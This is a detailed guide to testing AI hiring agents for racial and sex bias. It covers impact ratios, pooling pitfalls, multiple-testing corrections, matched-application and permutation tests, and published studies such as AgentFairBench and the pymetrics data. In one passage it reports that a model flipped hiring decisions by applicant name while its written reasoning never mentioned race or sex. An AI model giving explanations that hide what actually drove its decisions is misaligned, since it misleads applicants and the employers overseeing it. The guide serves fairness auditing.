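| Job B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 0.62, against X | 4.1 |
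| Both jobs | 200 of 300 (67%) | 190 of 300 (63%) | 0.95, against Y | 0.9 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is plausibly luck. The pooled result looks fine.

Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the agent advances 80% of both men and women for job A, and 20% of both for job B. If 200 men and 100 women apply for job A, and 100 men and 200 women apply for job B, the agent advances 180 of 300 men and 120 of 300 women. The pooled ratio is 0.67, although men and women advanced at the same rate within each job. An employer would waste time looking for bias in the agent's judgments when the difference comes from which jobs men and women applied for.

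Testing each job separately avoids both errors but often leaves too few applicants to detect a disparity. For example, suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to each of a chain's 50 stores, and the agent advances 10 men and 7 women at each. The impact ratio is 0.70 at every store, but z is only about 1.0, so none of the results is significant.

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a standard method for combining separate comparisons like these. At each store, 17 of 40 applicants advance. With equal treatment, the expected number of women among them would be 8.5, but the actual number is 1.5 lower. The test adds up these shortfalls, 75 women in all, and divides the total by the standard deviation expected from chance across the 50 stores, about 11, which gives a z of 6.7. Because the test compares men and women only within a store, a difference in where they apply cannot create a false gap.

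The combined test can still miss gaps that point in opposite directions. For jobs A and B above, it gives a z of only 0.6 because the surplus in one job offsets the shortfall in the other. An employer should therefore look at the separate ratios first and use the combined test to find a small gap that recurs across many jobs.

### Testing hundreds of jobs at once

An employer that tests enough jobs will get false alarms. If an agent treats everyone equally in 100 jobs, about five will still produce a significant z by chance.

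The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits this problem. The tester converts each z into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances. She ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the p-value at rank k is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. She then flags the jobs with the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged jobs should be false alarms.

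With five jobs, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, the tester flags three jobs with the correction and would flag four without it.

The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for an employer scanning many jobs to decide which ones to investigate further. A woman suing over the one job she applied for has a good argument that it shouldn't apply to her claim, since she didn't search through hundreds of jobs for a bad result.

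### What the pymetrics data showed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applies these methods on a larger scale than any single employer could. Its data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics' software screened every application.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a rejection, because a recruiter handling thousands of applications was unlikely to look further. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average.

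In aggregate, the software passed the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants. Earlier research by pymetrics had reached a similar conclusion.

The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the z-test was significant, which is stricter than the Guidelines. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

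| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not a share of all 1,746 positions. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and about 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants.) If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favored group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian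 applicants is 29,320.

Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 17% of the individual positions had adverse impact after correction. Sex made much less difference. Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women, and one had adverse impact on men.

These results are striking because the games contained no names, schools or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before using it. Evidently, measuring outcomes for real applicants is still necessary after a vendor has tried to debias a model.

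The main weakness is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they left out affected people who didn't report their race and positions where too few applicants did. This is convincing for the number of people affected, but less certain for the percentage of positions with adverse impact, because nobody knows whether the positions they could test resemble the others.

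The study also can't show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs or on whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less adverse impact.

### Rejected everywhere

The researchers used the same data to study a harm that impact ratios don't measure. A person turned down by one employer can normally hope for an independent evaluation from the next, but not if both use the same software.

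Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently rejected about 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected by all ten. The study's own baseline was more careful because it used each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline for every number of applications.

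For comparison, they reanalyzed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

Part of the pattern in the pymetrics data arose because the company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application made in that period. Any consistent measure, even a valid one, would also reject the same weak candidates repeatedly. The comparison experiment lacks that source of correlation because its applications were designed to be about equally attractive. The excess therefore doesn't prove unfairness, but it does mean that applying to more employers helped less than applicants might think.

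The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on 495 models, most of which the applicants had never encountered. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, a person would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

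### Applying this to an agent

Analyzing each position separately is at least as important for agents as for fixed formulas, but it may not be enough. In the pymetrics data, one fixed formula generally applied to all applicants for a position. An agent's criteria can change while a vacancy is open, so the tester has to split the records by the agent's configuration as well as by job.

Splitting applicants by configuration can leave few in each group. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications. If 50 men and 50 women apply under one configuration and 25 of the men advance, the gap is statistically significant only if 15 or fewer women advance, a ratio of 0.60 or less. A non-significant result from a vacancy of that size is therefore weak evidence that the agent is fair.

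The method used to rerun the 939 applicants can't be applied directly to agents. A pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, so the researchers could work out exactly what would have happened to people who never applied. An agent's outputs vary between runs, so a rerun only estimates how it tends to decide, and the saved record is the only reliable evidence of what it decided about a particular person.

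The 10.6% figure shouldn't be applied to agents either. It comes from game-based screening, which the researchers caution may differ from resume screening, and agents rely heavily on resumes. It is also unknown whether different employers' agents reject the same people. Many of these agents run on the same few language models, which could make their decisions similar, but different instructions and random variation between runs would make them less so. Measuring the overlap would require records of the same applicants across employers, which individual employers don't have.

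## Testing the agent with matched applications

If an employer's records show that its agent advanced 60% of men and 45% of women, the agent may have reacted to signs of an applicant's sex, or the men and women who applied may have had different qualifications. A matched-application test can distinguish between these explanations. The tester submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. The test also works before a vacancy opens, when the employer has no records to examine.

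### From human employers to agents

Social scientists have used the method on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up resumes. Resumes with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, and the gap in Kline, Rose and Walters' later experiment with large companies at 1.6 points.

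A human recruiter who received the same resume under two names would probably notice. Researchers therefore had to vary the resumes and average over many employers, so they learned about the labor market but little about any one recruiter. An agent can be run without memory of earlier versions of a resume, so a tester can measure a single configuration.

### Building the matched sets

The tester starts with applications that contain no clue to the applicant's group. For *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark covering hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 hiring profiles of 40 to 75 words each. The profiles contain no pronouns, ages or locations, and no school or employer that would suggest a group. Each profile gets six names, one for each combination of White, Black or Hispanic with male or female. The six versions form a matched set.

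Testers learn the most about bias from borderline applicants. Anthropic's Haiku, one of the models in the benchmark, advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong hiring profiles, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones. If a tester used only strong and weak profiles, a biased model could pass because its bias would rarely be large enough to change a decision. Including some weak profiles is still useful because they can reveal an agent that advances unqualified people from one group.

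Language models can write the applications cheaply, but a model asked to rewrite a man's resume for a woman may also change the qualifications. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, address this by generating a neutral resume first and adding the demographic signal in a separate step. They also recommend scoring the resumes with a model from a different family from the one that wrote them, because a model may score text in its own style higher.

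Using real applications makes the test more realistic, but they contain more clues to an applicant's race and gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, replaced names, pronouns and colleges, and removed mentions of husbands, wives and children. They then prompted the models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. This check is worth copying because finding no difference isn't evidence of equal treatment if the model didn't detect the applicants' race or gender.

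Each group needs several names, because models can react to particular names. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how models choose between options, Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had chosen the names to avoid racial and ethnic cues. With only one name per group, a tester could mistake a preference for a name for a preference for a group.

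A resume without a name is a poor baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named resumes with nameless copies and found that one Claude model rated Black, Hispanic and White names all higher than the nameless copy for a finance job. A tester who compared only the Black names with the nameless copy would have concluded that the model favored Black applicants.

### Running the versions and counting flips

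The agent should judge each version in a separate session. *Fragile preferences* reports that order effects in side-by-side comparisons are generally stronger than the effects of gender or names. The tester also has to reset any saved memory and candidate database between runs, or the agent may treat the second version as a duplicate. The agent's email tool should send to a test account.

The tester then resubmits each version unchanged to measure the noise floor. Morla and colleagues found that Anthropic's Haiku gave an identical application the same score only 35% of the time, and its scores moved by an average of 3.5 points out of 100. Two other Anthropic models, Sonnet and Fable, repeated their scores 45% and 56% of the time, respectively. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran with its randomness setting at zero, repeated its score 97% of the time. A tester still shouldn't assume that this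 setting removes the noise, because three identical requests to a locally run model set to zero once produced two different decisions.

The two basic measurements are flips and score gaps. A flip is a change in the decision when only the name changes. A score gap is the difference between the scores the agent gives two versions of an application, and it can reveal a bias too small to change many decisions.

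For flips, the direction matters more than the number. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications with a White name on one and a Black name on the other. It made different decisions in 1,396 pairs, of which 953 favored the White name and 443 the Black name. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Random variation would produce flips in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, checks whether the flips are more uneven than chance would explain. The split here, 953 to 443, is almost certainly not due to chance.

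### Why six versions differ more than two

With more than two groups, comparing the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each matched set with the noise floor can greatly overstate bias. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues found that the spread across their six names was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and they took this as evidence of substantial bias. They later proved that nearly all of it was an artifact of the comparison.

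Suppose an agent ignores names, and its scores for any one application vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average. If the tester runs six versions and subtracts the lowest score from the highest, the result will average about 10.1 points, because six scores are more likely than two to include an unusually high one and an unusually low one.

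To see where the factor comes from, pick any score x, and let F be the probability that a run scores x or less. The spread of k scores covers x unless all k of them fall on the same side of it. The probability that it covers x is therefore

1 − F^k − (1 − F)^k

The average spread between the highest and lowest scores is the probability that x falls between them, added up over all values of x. In the middle of the distribution, where F is 0.5, that probability is 0.50 for two scores and 0.97 for six, or 1.94 times as high. Where F is 0.1, it is 0.18 for two and 0.47 for six, or 2.60 times as high. For a normal distribution, the average spread is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six, so it is 2.25 times as large with six scores even when the agent has no bias.

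Decisions have the same problem. If an agent advances a certain applicant on 10% of runs whatever the name, two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six versions with different names will produce at least one disagreement 47% of the time. A tester could report that changing the name altered the decision for 47% of such applicants, even though the names had no effect.

To fix this, the tester uses the repeated runs to work out how far apart six scores would be from noise alone, and compares the actual spread with that. When Morla and colleagues made this change, results above the noise floor fell from 32 of 40 to 10. In most of those 10, Llama hardly varied between runs, so the comparison involved dividing by a number close to zero.

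### Shuffling the labels

Even a correct comparison of spreads can miss a small, consistent bias. If noise already spreads six scores over 10 points, taking 2 points from one group barely widens the spread. But if that group loses 2 points in every set, its average will drift below the others. A permutation test can detect this:

1. Average each group's scores over all the matched sets, and subtract the lowest group average from the highest.
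2. Shuffle the six group labels at random within each set, and calculate this gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

If names make no difference, the labels are arbitrary, and the real gap should look like a typical gap from shuffled labels. The tester shuffles labels only within sets because a strong candidate's six scores are all high, and mixing them with a weak candidate's scores would hide the effect of the name. The test works whatever distribution the noise follows, but it has to compare group averages. Shuffling labels can't change the highest and lowest scores in a set, so a test based on the spread between them would always give a p-value of 1.

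### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected the benchmark's 7,909 decisions from Haiku, Sonnet, Fable and Llama 3.1 8B in June and August 2026. In hiring, each model had to decide whether to advance the applicant and give a score from 0 to 100. The prompt came in up to five forms. One told the model to decide directly, another to reason step by step, and a third to simulate a debate between an advocate and a skeptical reviewer. A fourth let the model state that it would like one more piece of information, and the fifth was a control for prompt length.

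None of these forms involves a working agent, although the paper's title asks whether agents discriminate "when they act". Every decision was a single model call. One model played both sides of the debate, and requests for more information ran no tool and returned nothing. The benchmark therefore tests models as resume screeners. It doesn't have them search, send messages or draft criteria, which are the steps that distinguish a hiring agent.

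There were 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, 14 of them in hiring. The permutation test found a group difference in four after correction for multiple testing, all in hiring:

| Model | Prompt | Corrected p-value | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable | Simulated debate | 0.011 | 0.94 |
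| Sonnet | Simulated debate | 0.042 | 0.88 |

In all four, the versions with White men's names had the lowest average score. The highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points, which is less than the change in score when the same application is submitted to Haiku twice.

Sonnet's 0.774 is the only one of the 34 impact ratios below 0.80. Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the versions with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. Each group had 48 decisions (24 profiles, two runs each), so these rates correspond to 24 and 31 advanced versions. If Sonnet had advanced one more version with a White man's name, the ratio would have been 0.81.

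The direction of the bias is less certain than the table suggests. The permutation test shows that the groups differ, but not which one is lowest. White men's names came last on average in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later, which gives that ranking a little support. But in the largest gap in the study, 4.5 points, Black men's names scored lowest. That gap came from Haiku reasoning step by step, and it just missed significance. Three of the four models come from one company, and the August records give only a model's tier, such as Sonnet, without the exact version, so an employer couldn't be sure it was using the configuration that produced the 0.774.

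In two combinations, both using Llama, the six scores differed by more than noise would explain, but no group consistently scored higher. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million resume summaries, changing only the names, and used repeat runs with the same name to measure noise. The sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job varied more with the name than the factual sentences, which stayed mostly stable. Average length and tone hardly differed between groups. When a language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, names made the decisions less stable but did not consistently harm any group. An agent that passes summaries from one step to the next could be unstable in this way and still have an impact ratio close to 1.

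A test this small can also miss a shift against one group. With 24 profiles and two runs of each version, it has a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles and three runs, which raises the chance of detecting the smaller shift to 97%. With six names, that design takes 648 model calls, which cost less than $2 in total at the price they quote for Haiku. A real agent would cost more because it takes many steps per application, but probably not enough to deter an employer.

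### Real teaching applications and random resumes

Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a resume and a video interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5 based on the resume and interview transcript.

They first calculated ordinary impact ratios for the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a 5 counted as a pass, but worse if a 4 was enough. There was almost no difference at a pass mark of 3. The estimates were imprecise because there were so few applicants, and the ratios couldn't show whether the model or the applicant pool caused the differences.

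The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and gave them to eight language models. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia.

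The published article covers 11 models. Its *Supplemental Material* converts the ratings into hiring rates and finds differences of a few percentage points, largest at the strictest pass marks. Run-to-run noise was about half a point on the five-point scale. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still worth copying.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used randomization instead of matching. They generated about 361,000 resumes, drew each one's education, experience and skills at random from realistic distributions, and then assigned a name at random. With so many resumes, the groups' average qualifications should be almost equal. This approach covers a wider variety of applicants than matching does, but it needs far more resumes.

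GPT-3.5 scored the resumes from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Even small differences can change who advances, because many applicants score close to any given cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of applicants would advance. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's 1.4 percentage points lower. If the four groups were the same size, the impact ratio for Black men compared with Black women would be about 0.91, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

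### Why the studies disagree about who loses

Some studies find the opposite of AgentFairBench. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), White names beat Black names in 85.1% of tests. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* adds that Black names won in only 8.6%. (These are shares of tests, and don't indicate how large the differences were.)

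Part of the explanation is that the retrieval study measured the similarity between resumes and job descriptions, not models' decisions about whom to interview. Its models converted each document into a list of numbers, and the researchers compared the lists. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the slight preference for women and minorities comes from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behavior, partly to correct bias. Post-training may change a model's answers without removing the associations that a similarity measure detects. If so, an agent could favor one group when it searches for candidates and another when it scores them, so the tester needs to test both steps.

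Gao and colleagues offer a second explanation, the age of the model. They tested 14 models on yes-or-no callback decisions. GPT-3.5, the only one from 2023, favored White names and men's names. Most of the later models favored Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, and the rest showed no significant gap between Black and White names. This fits the idea that developers overcorrected.

However, the three studies that used GPT-3.5 got different results from it:

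| Study | Task | Result for race | Result for sex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a callback | White names favored | Men favored |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower than White men, Black women higher | Women favored |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Minorities favored | Women favored |

Different releases of GPT-3.5 may account for some of this, but the task, the resumes and the names differed too. Model age therefore can't be the full explanation, especially when the evidence for it comes from a single older model. Results for Llama 3.3 70B also differ between studies. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in its decisions, while in *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark that scores resumes in several occupations, it gave Asian and Black resumes noticeably lower scores.

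The result also depends on which groups are compared, and a study that looks only at race could miss a penalty against Black men. In the study by An and colleagues, Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, because the higher scores of Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that all five models in their later work favored women and most of them penalized Black men.

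An employer therefore can't infer the direction of its own agent's bias from published studies. It has to test its own configuration with realistic instructions and applications, because context can also change the result.

### Auditing one decision at a time

A rejected applicant may care more about whether her own rejection depended on her race or sex than about group averages. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes a method for checking individual decisions. The auditor lists the features that reveal a protected trait, changes them to the values typical of the more successful group, and scores the applicant again. If the cutoff is 75 and her score rises from 72 to 76, the method flags her rejection. It also ranks flagged cases so that human reviewers can start with the largest shifts.

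Barach tested this on census data about income and on criminal risk scores, so there is no evidence yet from hiring data or agents. On the income data, the size of the score shift separated decisions that depended on protected features from those that didn't with an accuracy of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the study defines a biased decision as one that changes in this same procedure. The more useful result is that reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers picked cases by group.

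Random variation in an agent's decisions is a serious problem for matched-application tests. If an agent would advance an applicant on half of its runs, its decision has a 50% chance of changing on a second run even if nobody edits the application. A single changed decision after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered. The auditor should run each version perhaps 20 times and compare how often the two advance. Rerunning the agent still can't establish what caused the original rejection.

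### What matched applications can't show

Names that signal race also signal social class, and a test that relies on names alone cannot fully separate the two. When Morla and colleagues asked two language models about the names in their benchmark, one model rated the Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% of the time and the other did so 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names. A low score for a Hispanic name might therefore reflect assumptions about immigration. Most names reveal little about age or disability, so the tester has to put those signals in the text, where they are harder to separate from qualifications. For example, a graduation year indicates both age and how much experience someone could have.

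An impact ratio from matched sets depends on which profiles the tester chose. Suppose an agent advances every strong applicant but only 60% of borderline men and 45% of borderline women. On borderline profiles alone, the ratio for women is 0.75. Adding an equal number of strong profiles raises it to 0.91, although the agent hasn't changed. The four-fifths rule was meant for real applicant pools, so testers should be wary of applying it to invented ones.

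A consistent pattern of flips shows that the agent treats people differently because of a signal of race or sex. This is closer to disparate treatment than to adverse impact, though a plaintiff would still have to address intent. The EEOC now gives priority to disparate treatment, so it may take more interest in such a result than in a low impact ratio. The same applies to results like Sonnet's, where White men did worse.

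The most important limitation of a matched test is that it can't detect adverse impact from criteria that are neutral on their face. Gaebler and colleagues call the method "a conservative measure of disparate impact" for this reason. An agent that never sees names would pass a name test, but it could still reject one group more often because of other information in the application. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, the impact ratios changed little, and software could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

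Matched applications hold qualifications equal, so they cannot show whether a job requirement excludes one group more than another. Duke Power's high school diploma requirement would have passed a matched-application test, because two applicants with the same schooling and different names would always have got the same answer. But Black men in North Carolina were far less likely than White men to have finished high school. An agent that requires a degree or an unbroken work history can exclude people in the same way, and detecting this requires data on real applicants.

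## Testing an agent whose criteria change with instructions and context

An employer's agent can show no adverse impact in past records and pass a matched-application test, but the employer may still know little about how the agent will affect applicants for the next vacancy, because both results cover only configurations already tested. The next manager may write a new configuration with a different impact ratio.

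### What one sentence can do

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a sales job, and the employer has time for 30 interviews. Of these applicants, 50 men and 50 women meet the requirements. The agent has no reason to prefer any of them over the others, so it picks about 15 men and 15 women, an impact ratio of about 1.00.

The manager then adds a sentence: "Prefer candidates who will fit a fast-moving team." Resumes don't list this quality, so the agent has to use a proxy. Suppose it uses startup experience, which 20 of the qualified men and 10 of the qualified women have. It picks those 30 people, and the ratio for women falls to 0.50. Another model might read the same sentence as a preference for recent graduates, which would count against older applicants.

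A matched-application test would miss the preference for startups, as it would have missed Duke Power's diploma rule. To detect the preference before the job opens, the employer can run saved applications from an earlier vacancy through the agent with and without the new sentence. The sentence might also change how the model responds to names, and testing for that requires matched applications.

### Company culture text and anti-bias instructions

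In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured how context changes the effect of applicants' names on models' interview decisions. They put names associated with Black and White men and women on 111 real information technology resumes and asked seven models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The simple prompts gave no details about the employer, while the realistic ones named Meta, listed job locations and quoted the company's careers page, which gives "Move fast" as a core value.

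In the simple setting, the average gap between Black and White applicants was at most about 2 percentage points for any model. With Meta's text, the gap was 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, it rose from 2 points to more than 11. These gaps favored Black applicants. Gaps by sex were generally smaller and favored women.

These are Mistral's results, with impact ratios calculated from the acceptance rates that Karvonen and Marks published:

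| Instruction against bias | Simple: White / Black accepted | Ratio | With Meta's text: White / Black accepted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder that discrimination is illegal | 90.1% / 90.1% | 1.00 | 29.7% / 44.1% | 0.67 |
| Warning against favoring or disfavoring any group | 82.0% / 83.8% | 0.98 | 30.2% / 34.2% | 0.88 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 90.1% / 91.0% | 0.99 | 36.0% / 50.9% | 0.71 |
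| Long statement on equal opportunity | 81.5% / 86.6% | 0.94 | 39.8% / 52.8% | 0.75 |

The seven models and four instructions make 28 combinations. In the simple setting, the lowest ratio by race is 0.94. With Meta's text, six combinations have ratios below 0.80.

Meta's page contains some language about diversity, which seemed a likely cause of the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks removed it and retested the three commercial models, the gaps stayed about the same size. Text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

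The company text may have produced a racial gap partly by making the models more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of resumes in the simple setting and 40% with Meta's text. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter. Consistent with this, the three commercial models accepted most resumes and showed no measurable racial gap, even with Meta's text, when they had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this part.) The gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Under one of the anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o then accepted 6.3% of White applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.50.

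Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, though. With Meta's text, Mistral accepted 37% of resumes under the legal reminder and 32% under the warning, yet the racial gap was 14 points under the reminder and 4 under the warning.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case, it accepted a resume under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same resume under the name "Todd Baker". It described the government experience as transferable for Williams but listed it as one of the reasons for rejecting Baker.

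Newer models have replaced all of these, so the size and direction of the gaps may no longer apply. The lesson for testers is to use the employer's real company text and real level of selectivity. Morla and colleagues similarly read the study as a warning that a bias estimate is only as informative as the context in which it was measured.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Because instructions worked so unreliably, Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Race and sex tend to correspond to particular directions in those numbers. The method, affine concept editing, removes the differences along these directions:

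1. Run the model on made-up descriptions of people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model reads an application, replace every activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

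After the last step, every activation has the same position, *b*, along that direction. If descriptions of White people averaged 3 and descriptions of Black people averaged 7, the edit would set every activation to 5.

The edit cut the average gap across the four instructions to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the resumes had no names and signaled race through membership in a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. Some individual combinations had larger gaps, including one of 4.5 points that now favored White applicants.

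The edit lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also raised the share of applicants that one model accepted from 54% to 67% in the Meta setting, so an employer would have to treat the edited model as a new configuration and test it again. Most employers couldn't use the method, because it requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent out models rarely give customers. The edit only reduces the effect of signs of race and sex, so an edited agent could still favor applicants with startup experience.

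### The wording of the job posting

Managers who never write instructions for an agent still write job postings, and these can have a similar effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt described the candidate only by sex or race. For the comparison by race, each pair of postings had the same job title, but one used inclusive language and the other used phrases like "seamless cultural fit".

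| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi emphasize the change column, which shows the largest drop for Black candidates. An adverse impact test would instead compare the groups within one posting, which leads to a rather different conclusion. Black and White candidates had nearly equal averages under the "cultural fit" wording, while White candidates scored 1.29 points lower than Black candidates under the inclusive wording. The average also hides the result for one model, Mistral, which scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White candidates when the posting stressed cultural fit.

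The results for sex follow the same pattern. Women's average fell from 7.53 for postings that stressed cooperation to 6.72 for postings with words like "competitive" and "decisive". Men's average fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which was not a significant change. But women were only 0.13 points behind men within the competitive postings, and they were 0.42 points ahead within the cooperative ones.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that stating only the candidate's race probably exaggerates these effects. The models also judged whether a job suited a person, not whether the person met the job's requirements. Still, a seemingly stylistic change moved the scores enough that an employer can't assume results from an old posting will hold for a new one.

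### The format of the decision

Two employers can use the same model and job posting but ask for the decision in different ways. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 resumes for jobs in Singapore. The resumes for each job had identical qualifications and no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at ethnicity and sex. The models either compared two resumes or scored each one separately, with the highest-scoring resumes shortlisted. Overall, they favored resumes with details associated with Chinese and White men, but the size of the disparity depended on whether they compared or scored the resumes.

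Asking for a short explanation did not consistently reduce the disparities, and it increased them for some models and settings. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, by contrast, asking for reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt became more selective. A tester should therefore use the employer's format, including any request for an explanation.

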